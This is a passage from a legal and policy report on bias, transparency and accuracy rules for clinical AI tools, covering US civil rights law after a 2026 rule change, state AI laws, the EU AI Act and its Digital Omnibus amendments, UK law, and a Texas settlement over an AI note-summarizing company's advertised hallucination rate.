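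Sara Rosenbaum, a professor emerita of health law, had already criticized the Justice Department's version. Rosenbaum (2026) points out that the word "intentional" does not appear in Title VI, and that the officials who wrote the first regulations, just after Congress passed the law, interpreted it to cover discriminatory effects. Many design choices in large health programs, such as where to put a clinic or whether to pay for interpreters, do not mention race but can still exclude people. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, objected that the same rule would require patients to prove intent to challenge delays in treatment or unequal costs, and that the public had no chance to comment. The health department also skipped public comment.

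The administration has the stronger precedent on the wording of the statute. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated it as settled that the central ban in Title VI reaches only intentional discrimination. But the Court assumed, without deciding, that agencies could issue regulations against unequal effects under a separate section of the law, and it did not require them to repeal those regulations. The July rule was therefore partly a policy choice, and the critics' practical argument deserves an answer on its merits. The fear that hospitals would balance outcomes by race is weak for a tool like the cost-based score, because its developer could remove most of the bias by predicting illness instead of cost, without considering any patient's race.

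*Sandoval* also held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the effects regulations, so only the government could. LeadingAge concludes that, now that the department has deleted its own version, people with a claim based on discriminatory effects against a recipient have effectively no recourse under Title VI.

### Two tools under the current law

The change matters little for the 2009 kidney equation. If a hospital still used it, two patients with identical blood tests would get different kidney function estimates because of their race, which is explicit disparate treatment. Because race is an input, the duties to identify the tool and mitigate its risks also clearly apply.

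A hospital might reply that it meant no harm and considered the multiplier more accurate. Courts have generally held that a good motive does not excuse an explicit racial classification, although they have not ruled on whether this applies to a clinical formula under Section 1557. The defense has been less plausible since 2021, because hospitals now have an alternative without race that the main professional bodies endorse.

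For a score with no race input, such as the cost-based one, the law is much less certain.

| | Kidney equation of 2009 | Score with no race input |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to identify under 92.210(b) | Yes, because race is an input | Not because of race, but yes if it uses age, sex or disability |
| Disparate treatment by race | Yes, on its face | Only if someone chose the inputs or target because of their effect on a racial group |
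| Disparate impact under Title VI | HHS no longer enforces it | HHS no longer enforces it |
| Disparate impact under Section 1557 | Seldom needed | Disputed |

Much of the right-hand column follows from the text of the rules and HHS's explanations of them. HHS said in 2024 that hospitals need not identify every tool whose inputs measure race indirectly, because there are too many possible proxies. It also said that proxy discrimination is unlawful, and urged caution with tools known to use such inputs. A developer who chose postal codes in order to exclude Black patients would be discriminating intentionally.

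More often, a hospital learns that its score ranks one group too low and keeps using it because a replacement is expensive. Under Supreme Court precedent on intent, the decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of the harm, and knowing about it is not enough. HHS says its civil rights office will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it looks for intent. A subgroup evaluation that a hospital received and ignored could be part of that evidence, though it probably would not be enough alone.

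Whether Section 1557 independently prohibits unequal effects is disputed. Rosenbaum calls disparate impact a core feature of its design. In its January 2025 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights treats the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen, as a tool that may require mitigation because it tends to overestimate oxygen levels in patients of color. This supports Rosenbaum's view, because an oximeter has no race input and the concern can only be its effects.

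The opposing argument is that Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds and means of enforcement from older statutes, including Title VI for race, so a claim about race should meet the Title VI standard. Some courts have agreed, while others have held that Section 1557 has its own standards. The 2024 rule also refers recipients to the department's Title VI regulations for specific prohibitions, so deleting the effects provision from those regulations arguably removed it from Section 1557 too. The current department seems more likely to accept the opposing argument, whatever the courts eventually decide. A hospital's legal risk from unequal racial effects under federal law is therefore low for now, but it could rise again under another administration.

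Critics have another argument, based on the wording of 92.210. Most clinical scores, including the cost-based one, use age and sex, so hospitals have to identify them under paragraph (b). Paragraph (c) then requires hospitals to mitigate "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", and does not limit this to discrimination by the trait that triggered the duty. On this reading, a hospital would have to consider racial bias in a score that uses age and sex but not race. But the argument depends on whether an unintended effect counts as discrimination.

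Federal law now concentrates on what goes into a tool and says much less about its results.

The July rule also affects how a hospital can fix a biased tool. Setting a lower alert threshold for Black patients would treat patients differently by race, and the department has deleted the provision that allowed special consideration for underserved groups. Changing the target, retraining on more varied data or adding a better measurement avoids this problem because the new tool applies the same rule to everyone. The July rule doesn't prohibit measuring a tool's performance by race, which is different from deciding patients' care by race. Still, Rosenbaum worries that the Justice Department's suspicion of racial classifications could endanger collection of the data that subgroup evaluations need.

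### Sex, age and disability

The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, which do not cover sex, age or disability. Each of these grounds has its own statute and exceptions.

**Sex.** Section 1557 takes its ban on sex discrimination from Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. The 2021 kidney equation still uses sex, so a hospital has to identify it under 92.210. Mitigation could mean showing that sex improves the estimate, since men and women of the same age produce different amounts of creatinine on average. Whether Title IX covers unintended effects is disputed, because its central ban closely follows the wording of Title VI. Since *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, the department no longer treats gender identity as part of sex under Section 1557.

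Age has the broadest exceptions. The Age Discrimination Act allows distinctions by age that are necessary to a program's normal operation, and HHS accepts that using age often has a sound clinical purpose, while it calls the use of race "highly suspect". A hospital may satisfy paragraph (c) by showing that good clinical evidence supports using age as an input, but that would not necessarily justify poor performance. For example, there may be a good reason for a sepsis alert to use age, but if it catches half as large a share of cases in young adults as in old adults, it may still need a different threshold. HHS's age regulations also mention discriminatory effects, with exceptions for reasonable factors other than age.

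Protection against unintended harm is strongest for disability. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires meaningful access to federally funded programs, and often an adjustment for the individual. The HHS Office for Civil Rights letter gives the example of an emergency triage flowchart that ranks patients by their expected response to treatment. The flowchart may discriminate if it screens out disabled people without assessing each one, or if it makes no allowance for those who need longer to recover. Courts disagree about how far disability law covers unintended effects, and one federal appeals court, in a case about an insurer's drug coverage, has rejected disparate-impact claims under it altogether. The administration has also narrowed who is protected through a final rule that weakened protection for people with gender dysphoria, according to *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration's Final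 HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026), a statement by the National Women's Law Center, which opposed the change.

### Enforcement so far

The department has not penalized a hospital under 92.210 for a biased clinical tool in any known public case. The nearest precedent concerned disability and age. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the civil rights office investigated state plans for rationing hospital care, and six states revised theirs, according to HHS. The office gave the states extensive technical help in rewriting their guidelines, and it would probably handle a first case about software the same way.

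HHS's recent work on race has had a different focus. In September 2026 it announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions (HHS, 2026). The case shows that the department is willing to use Section 1557 against what it regards as disparate treatment by race, but not that it will investigate a risk score with unequal effects.

Individuals can also sue under Section 1557, at least for intentional discrimination, but they first have to discover that a tool affected their care, which is difficult when nobody has to tell them. Many laboratories printed two kidney results side by side, so a Black patient could see the effect of the race multiplier on the report. Patients get no such report when they are left out of care management because of a score.

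### State laws that reach unequal effects

States can prohibit disparate impact whatever the federal department does, and New York's regulators relied on state law when they challenged the cost-based score in 2019.

California's Government Code section 11135 bans discrimination in state-funded programs. Its regulations extend the ban to methods that have a discriminatory effect, and people can sue for a court order to stop the practice. The law probably covers most hospitals in the state, because they treat patients on Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid. In a January 2025 advisory on AI in health care, the state's attorney general warned that a system may be unlawful if it predicts need from past claims and so denies services to groups that previously had poor access to care. The cost-based score has almost exactly this flaw. The advisory does not create new law, but it shows how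 the state's chief enforcer interprets existing law.

A separate California statute, SB 1120, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. An insurer that uses AI to decide whether care is medically necessary must ensure that the tool does not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law.

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules under its own anti-discrimination law in December 2025. The rules apply to automated tools and cover places open to the public, including hospitals and clinics. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, by contrast prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.

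Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone furthest, by requiring both developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including some used in health care, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this to include unlawful differences in impact. It would have given developers a direct anti-discrimination duty, which they generally lack under 92.210. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and relies mainly on notice, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Colorado's older civil rights laws still apply.

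In a December 2025 executive order, the federal government had singled out the Colorado act for criticism and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. California's section 11135 is less exposed to such a challenge because it is a general civil rights law that predates modern AI and applies equally to a paper form. A hospital in California or New Jersey can still be liable for using a score with no race input if the score harms one racial group more than others. A Texas hospital using the same score faces much less risk, so it has less legal reason to test it.

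## European Union and United Kingdom rules for medical AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to examine their data for bias and to tell buyers how well the systems perform. The Act became law in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of its duties for medical AI, to December 2027 for some tools and August 2028 for others. Until then, EU law on these tools consists mainly of the medical device regulations, which cover safety much more than fairness. Software that reads chest X-rays and a system that ranks emergency department patients by urgency fall under the Act in different ways.

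The Act calls the developer a "provider". According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds and uses its own emergency triage system is therefore both provider and deployer. The Act also covers developers outside the EU, so a US company selling to a hospital in Lyon has the same duties as a French one.

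### Two routes to high-risk status

Software that marks suspected tumors on an X-ray is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A separate regulation, the IVDR, covers laboratory tests. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. Before selling it, the developer must have it assessed by a notified body, an independent testing organization approved by a national authority. Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a product high-risk if one of the product laws listed in Annex I covers it and requires an outside assessment. The X-ray software meets both conditions, so it is high-risk.

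The triage system is high-risk under Article 6(2) of the Act because Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A developer can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. But systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's health, so a tool that estimates how urgently each patient needs a doctor does not qualify.

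The two routes also lead to different checks. A notified body examines the X-ray reader, but the developer of a triage system that is not a medical device assesses its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only ones on the Annex III list that can require outside assessment.

Many triage systems will fall under both routes, because software that assesses a patient's condition usually has a medical purpose, which makes it a device. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires developers of such systems to follow the device procedure. It doesn't specify which of the two start dates applies, so a cautious developer would prepare for the earlier one.

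The MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own patients under lighter rules, without a notified body. An X-ray reader built in-house therefore seems to fail the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so it may not be classed as high-risk under that article. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 studies, lists this exemption among the points where it remains uncertain how the MDR and the AI Act interact.

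A hospital can also become a provider unintentionally. If it sets up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients, it turns the chatbot into a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The amended Act then requires the chatbot's original developer to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The developer can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. If such statements become standard in the terms of general models, hospitals that ignore them will still have all the provider's duties but a much weaker claim to the information they need.

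### What developers will have to do

Article 10 contains the main duty on bias. The developer of the X-ray reader will have to examine its training and test data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the patients whose X-rays the tool will read, and must suit the place where the hospital will use it. Data from Boston may not be good enough for a hospital in rural Romania.

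Article 10 also covers label bias by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer of a cost-based risk score would have had to write down that it was treating spending as a measure of illness, and an assessor could then have questioned that assumption. Similarly, a developer of an AI that reads X-rays would have to state whether a "tumor" in the training data means one that a biopsy confirmed or one that a radiologist only suspected.

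The reference to prohibited discrimination makes this duty broader than current US federal policy on race. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to health care and bans indirect discrimination, the EU's term for disparate impact, unless there is a good reason for the practice. A developer therefore can't dismiss a gap between ethnic groups as unintended.

But the Act does not set a maximum gap, name a fairness measure or list the groups to compare. The EU expected technical standards to supply much of this detail. Semedo and colleagues report that the harmonized standards developers usually rely on to show compliance don't yet exist for AI devices, including standards for bias, data quality and explainability. In the meantime, some companies use FDA guidance to help them through the EU process.

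Three other duties determine who learns the results.

**Technical documentation.** Article 11 and Annex IV require a file that describes what the system optimizes, how the developer tested it, and how accurate it is for specific groups of people. Regulators and notified bodies can see the file, but hospitals have no general right to. Small companies may use a shorter form, which notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many medical AI developers are smaller than that, so the short form may become the usual one.

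Article 13 requires the instructions for use, which hospitals receive, to state the tool's purpose, its accuracy and how the developer measured it, the known circumstances that could create risks, and how to interpret the output. The instructions must also give performance for specific groups "when appropriate", a phrase a developer could exploit to leave out an embarrassing result. Still, Article 13 will be binding when it takes effect, whereas the FDA's detailed advice on reporting results by subgroup is only a draft recommendation.

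Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A developer could comply by adding a warning to the screen, but the X-ray experiments on hospital clinicians suggest that awareness won't be enough. A better design might have the radiologist record a first opinion before the software shows its result, though the Act doesn't require this.

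Developers who breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, and now small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing whether an AI system that reads X-rays misses more tumors in one ethnic group requires data on patients' ethnicity. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories. The X-rays themselves are health data, so the developer needs a legal basis for using them even if it collects no ethnicity data.

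The original AI Act contained an exception for developers who test high-risk systems for bias. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to the developers of other AI systems. Unlike the duties it supports, Article 4a already applies, so developers can begin testing now. It sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
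- Technical limits on re-use protect the data, along with strong security such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it strictly needed the data.

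A developer testing accuracy can often meet the first condition, because synthetic scans cannot show how a tool performs on real patients. The ban on sharing is a bigger obstacle because it appears to prevent hospitals from pooling ethnicity records in a shared database. Hospitals could instead combine only their results, as the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study did. Hospitals and researchers may also be able to use other GDPR exceptions, such as the one for scientific research, but these have their own conditions.

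The deletion rule protects patients but makes later bias checks harder. A developer that deletes ethnicity records after correcting a bias can't repeat the same test when it updates the model a year later.

Article 4a gives deployers only a permission, and its text states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. It also does not help where the data were never collected, and hospitals in several EU countries do not routinely record ethnicity.

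### What hospitals will have to do

Article 26 will apply to hospitals using either tool. They will have to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where they control the input data, they will have to make sure it suits the tool's purpose, so a hospital could not use portable bedside X-rays with an AI reader designed for standard ones. They will also have to monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

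None of these rules clearly requires a hospital to validate a tool locally. The hospital has to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so how closely it checks the tool depends largely on what the developer wrote. If the instructions don't mention results by ethnicity or sex, a hospital that never compares them has probably complied with Article 26.

Hospitals that use the triage system have further duties under Article 27, which requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The hospital has to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how patients can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus lets hospitals reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR often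 requires. The written assessment may well prompt a hospital to ask the developer for results by group, but Article 27 doesn't oblige the hospital to test anything.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation. A patient whom a hospital ranked as non-urgent based on an AI system's output, and who believes this harmed their health, can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

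Articles 27 and 86 do not cover the X-ray reader, because they apply to systems on the Annex III list and not to those that are high-risk only as products. A missed tumor can harm a patient as badly as a wrong place in the queue, yet the Act gives the patient with the missed tumor no right to an explanation. There is some logic in treating triage differently, because it decides who goes first and each patient has an interest in knowing why others were put ahead, while an X-ray reader is closer to a measuring instrument. But some X-ray software also moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. If an emergency department uses it that way, a patient could plausibly argue that it has become a triage system.

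### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 because the technical standards and national authorities that the AI Act depends on were late. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and took effect three days later. Without it, the duties for the triage system would have started on August 2.

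The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | X-ray reader | Triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Device regulations: clinical evidence, outside assessment, incident reports | In force | In force if it is also a device |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | In force | In force |
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias testing (Article 4a) | In force | In force |
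| Developer's duties (Articles 10, 11, 13 and 14) | August 2, 2028 (was August 2027) | December 2, 2027 (was August 2026) |
| Hospital's duties (Article 26) | August 2, 2028 (was August 2027) | December 2, 2027 (was August 2026) |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Does not apply | December 2, 2027 (was August 2026) |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Does not apply | In practice, not before December 2, 2027 |

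The right in the last entry, Article 86, has formally existed since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed rules include those that make a system high-risk, so a patient who invoked Article 86 today would probably fail.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which had required hospitals and developers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

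If a developer lawfully sells at least one unit of a tool before the high-risk requirements start to apply, the EU AI Act also lets the developer keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. An AI tool for reading X-rays launched in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, but the Act doesn't specify whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

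This gives developers of medical software a bad incentive to launch early and then leave the product unchanged. Correcting drift or closing a gap between groups often means retraining the model. If retraining counts as a significant design change, a developer who fixes bias this way takes on all the duties that a competitor avoids by ignoring it.

### The dispute over double regulation

The medical device industry wants the EU to regulate its AI through the device regulations alone. Its trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. The software's developer already has to prove clinical validity, manage safety throughout the product's life and monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful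 patient safety check". It makes the same argument about glucose monitors that contain AI.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by laws listed in Section A of its Annex I. They apply to products under Section B laws only if a later measure under the product's own law adopts them. Parliament voted in March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep devices subject to both the AI Act's requirements and those of medical device law. MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed, with the final Omnibus moving machinery to Section B and leaving medical devices in Section A.

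The industry could still get devices moved to Section B through a revision of the device regulations that the Commission proposed in December 2025 (European Parliament, 2025). According to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them. On December 3, 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text before the proposal can become law, and until then the X-ray reader remains subject to the AI Act.

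Critics see the exemption as a loss of protection. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee's vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks. European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, had opposed the whole Omnibus when the Commission proposed it, calling it a major rollback of EU digital protections. The rights-based objection to the exemption is that device law covers whether a product is safe and works as intended, while the AI Act also covers whether it discriminates.

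Under the AI Act, the notified body checks a device against both the Act and the medical device rules in one procedure, and the developer can keep one technical file and one quality management system, so part of the industry's complaint is exaggerated. Its stronger argument is that the regulatory system isn't ready. Semedo and colleagues found that 62 of the 70 studies they reviewed reported problems with the regulatory framework, including different approaches to risk management and to monitoring after sale. (Three of the researchers work for a consulting company, but most of the studies came from universities.) Notified bodies also doubt they have the resources to meet new deadlines for their existing device work, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

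Those are reasons to delay and to remove real duplication, and the Omnibus already does both. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, which of the Act's duties it will limit for products covered by other laws that give equal or better protection. The Commission could limit the duty to monitor a product after sale, because the MDR has detailed rules on it, but probably not the duty to examine data for bias, which has no equivalent in the MDR.

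Moving devices to Section B would remove much more. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products listed there, and Articles 26 and 4a are not among them. Hospitals would lose their duties under the Act to oversee and monitor AI devices, and device law would not replace those duties because it mainly binds manufacturers. Developers could also lose the explicit permission to use ethnicity data to test for bias, unless the revised device regulations provided their own. Parliament and the Council should prefer the narrower route because it addresses the industry's legitimate complaint with less harm to patients. One expert quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the move to Section B but expected a "disorderly transition" first.

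### The United Kingdom's existing law

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the X-ray reader is a medical device under 2002 regulations, which the MHRA enforces. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. A triage system has no special status in UK law, so the device rules apply only if it has a medical purpose.

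The Equality Act 2010 is the most important British statute on bias, although it was not written for software. It prohibits indirect discrimination in services, including health care, unless the provider can justify the practice. It also requires public bodies, including National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

The Court of Appeal applied the second duty to AI in 2020, in a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The force had not tried to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court ruled that the force had breached its duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check, even though nobody had proved that the software was biased. The same duty binds an NHS hospital that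 buys AI software to read X-rays, so the hospital takes a legal risk if it accepts confidentiality as a reason for not disclosing the software's results by ethnicity.

NHS clinical safety standards, which are mandatory in England, also divide risk management between the manufacturer and the organization that deploys the software. The manufacturer must identify its software's hazards and document how it controls them, and the deploying organization must do the same for its own setting. The standards cover harm to patients in general and do not prescribe comparisons between groups.

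### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules, and published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). A hospital doctor and a general practitioner chaired the commission, which drew on public dialogues, large surveys, a call for evidence and expert working groups. According to the report, people mostly accepted that the health service would use AI, but wanted human oversight, clear accountability and assurance that someone would act on their concerns.

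The commission groups its recommendations under three headings. The first, "proportionate lifecycle regulation", treats approval as one stage of supervision, which continues while hospitals use the tool. The second, "system-wide responsibility and safe management", presents safety as a task for the whole health system rather than the manufacturer alone. The third is "trust, transparency and predictability".

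The commission's test for bias, which applies to all its recommendations, is that AI should be judged by its impact on everyone, not only the majority. It wants AI to narrow health inequalities, or at least not widen them. Applied strictly, this rules out approving a tool on its average accuracy alone. DeepDerm, the skin lesion classifier that missed most cancers on dark skin, would fail the test however high its overall accuracy. But to enforce the test, a regulator would also have to specify which groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap between them.

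The commission's recommendations are proposals, and the government does not appear to have published a formal response as of early December 2026. Some would not need a new act of Parliament. The MHRA can change its own guidance, and the NHS can write requirements into its purchase contracts, which would reach most of the British market. Ministers can also amend the device regulations under powers Parliament gave them in 2021, but those powers cover only medical devices, so binding rules for other clinical software would need a different legal basis.

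## The Texas settlement over an accuracy claim for AI-written notes

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled a dispute with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, over an error rate the company had advertised. The state relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a 1973 consumer protection law that applies to almost anything a business sells, so it did not need an AI statute.

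### The advertised rate and the state's allegation

The software is a generative tool that summarizes a patient's condition and treatment from their record for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement of the settlement (2024). Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading".

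The state's investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement did not give the true rate.

A year earlier, Pieces Technologies (2023) had reported a severe hallucination rate of "<.001", or less than 0.1% (1 in 1,000), after its first million summaries. The later advertising said "<.001%", or less than 1 in 100,000. The lower figure could reflect a better product, a narrower definition or a misplaced percent sign, and a buyer who saw only the number could not tell which.

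Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports the company's objections to the state's announcement: the agreement does not mention safety, it imposes no financial penalty, and the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. Pieces had built its own system, based on severity.

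The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which Texas law does not treat as an admission of a violation. No court decided whether the advertised rate was true. But if the company breaks its promises, a court can treat the breach as initial evidence that it violated the act.

The product remained in use after the dispute. MetroHealth, the public hospital system in Cleveland, later chose Pieces as its AI platform. In 2025 Smarter Technologies bought the company and used its technology in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

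### What Pieces agreed to disclose

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) sets out the terms:

| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| Metrics | When marketing cites a measure of the tool's output, define it and explain how the company calculated it. Alternatively, hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. |
| Training | Tell customers what type of data and models the company used to train the product. |
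| Limits and risks | State the intended purpose and any limits the company knows of or reasonably could know of, including the risk of injury from a wrong output. |
| Misuse | Describe misuses that make errors or harm more likely, and how to prevent them. |

Pieces also may not mislead customers about accuracy or testing methods, or conceal payments to people who endorse its products. The duties run through 2029 with periodic state monitoring, although the state can end them early on request (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*).

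These duties resemble the federal model card rule, but they apply to only one company. They set no minimum accuracy, and the terms WilmerHale lists do not include results by patient group. The auditor option also gives a hospital less information than disclosure, because the hospital would learn that an auditor had confirmed the rate but not necessarily what "severe" meant.

### How consumer law creates a duty to be truthful

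The Texas act prohibits false, misleading or deceptive trade practices, including claiming that a product has qualities it lacks and withholding known facts to win a sale. The state does not have to show that the product injured a patient. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World (2024). The attorney general's role is especially important for hospitals, because business buyers with assets of $25 million or more cannot sue under the act.

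Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes from the settlement that states can regulate AI without new legislation. Other states have similar consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces a ban on deceptive practices and expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

The FTC has since applied this principle to other AI companies. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it had scored 53% in a test. Texas opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The IntelliVision case is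 the most relevant to clinical AI, because a developer that tells hospitals its tool is "free of bias" is making the same kind of claim.

Consumer law has a serious weakness as a source of transparency because it acts mainly on what companies choose to say. A vendor that publishes no error rate has little to defend, so saying less may be the safest course once the federal model card duties end on December 28, 2026. Laws that require disclosure work better alongside consumer law, because a regulator can check each required statement. Cooley (2026) warns companies of the risk of misrepresentation under new state AI laws, including California's law on disclosing training data.

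### Why the claim takes 300,000 notes

To support an error rate below 1 in 100,000, a company has to check far more than 100,000 notes. Suppose the true rate is *p* and a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen notes. The chance of finding no error is (1 − p)^n, which for a small *p* is very close to e^(−np). To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the company needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

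**e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = 2.996 / p, or about 3 / p**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single error raises the number by more than half.

| Claimed rate is below | Notes needed if none has an error | Notes needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, but checking them takes a long time. In research reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary. At that speed, checking 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. Even at five minutes each, it would take more than 12 years.

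Software can check notes faster, but someone must then test the software's accuracy. Abridge, another maker of note-writing software, says its system caught 97% of unsupported statements, according to HLTH (2025), but the company used its own benchmark. If reviewers miss half of all severe errors, finding none in 300,000 notes supports a claim that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, rather than below 1 in 100,000.

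Hospital staff could not verify the advertised error rate from experience. At 1 error in 100,000 notes, a doctor who signs ten notes a day, 250 days a year, would see one error in 40 years on average. Buyers therefore depend on the developer's evidence.

The formula also assumes that the notes are a random sample and that errors in them are independent. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If a wrong diagnosis enters one summary and carries over into the next, a patient's 14 summaries provide much less information than 14 summaries for different patients. The choice of notes also matters because short, simple stays give a tool fewer chances to make errors. A count based on staff complaints leaves out every error that staff overlooked.

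### Who decides what an error is

The reported error rate depends on which errors a reviewer counts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians identified 11 errors in AI-written summaries of simulated patient records but labeled only one a hallucination. That summary said a diabetes drug dose was raised because the patient's blood sugar was worsening, when the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the drug well. A company that counted only hallucinations in these summaries would report one error instead of 11.

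Counting only "severe" hallucinations reduces the count further. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, classified 10 of 19 hallucinations as major because they affected diagnosis or management. Five of the six outright fabrications were major.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. If one sentence in 1,000 is wrong and a note has 30 sentences, about 3% of notes contain an error.

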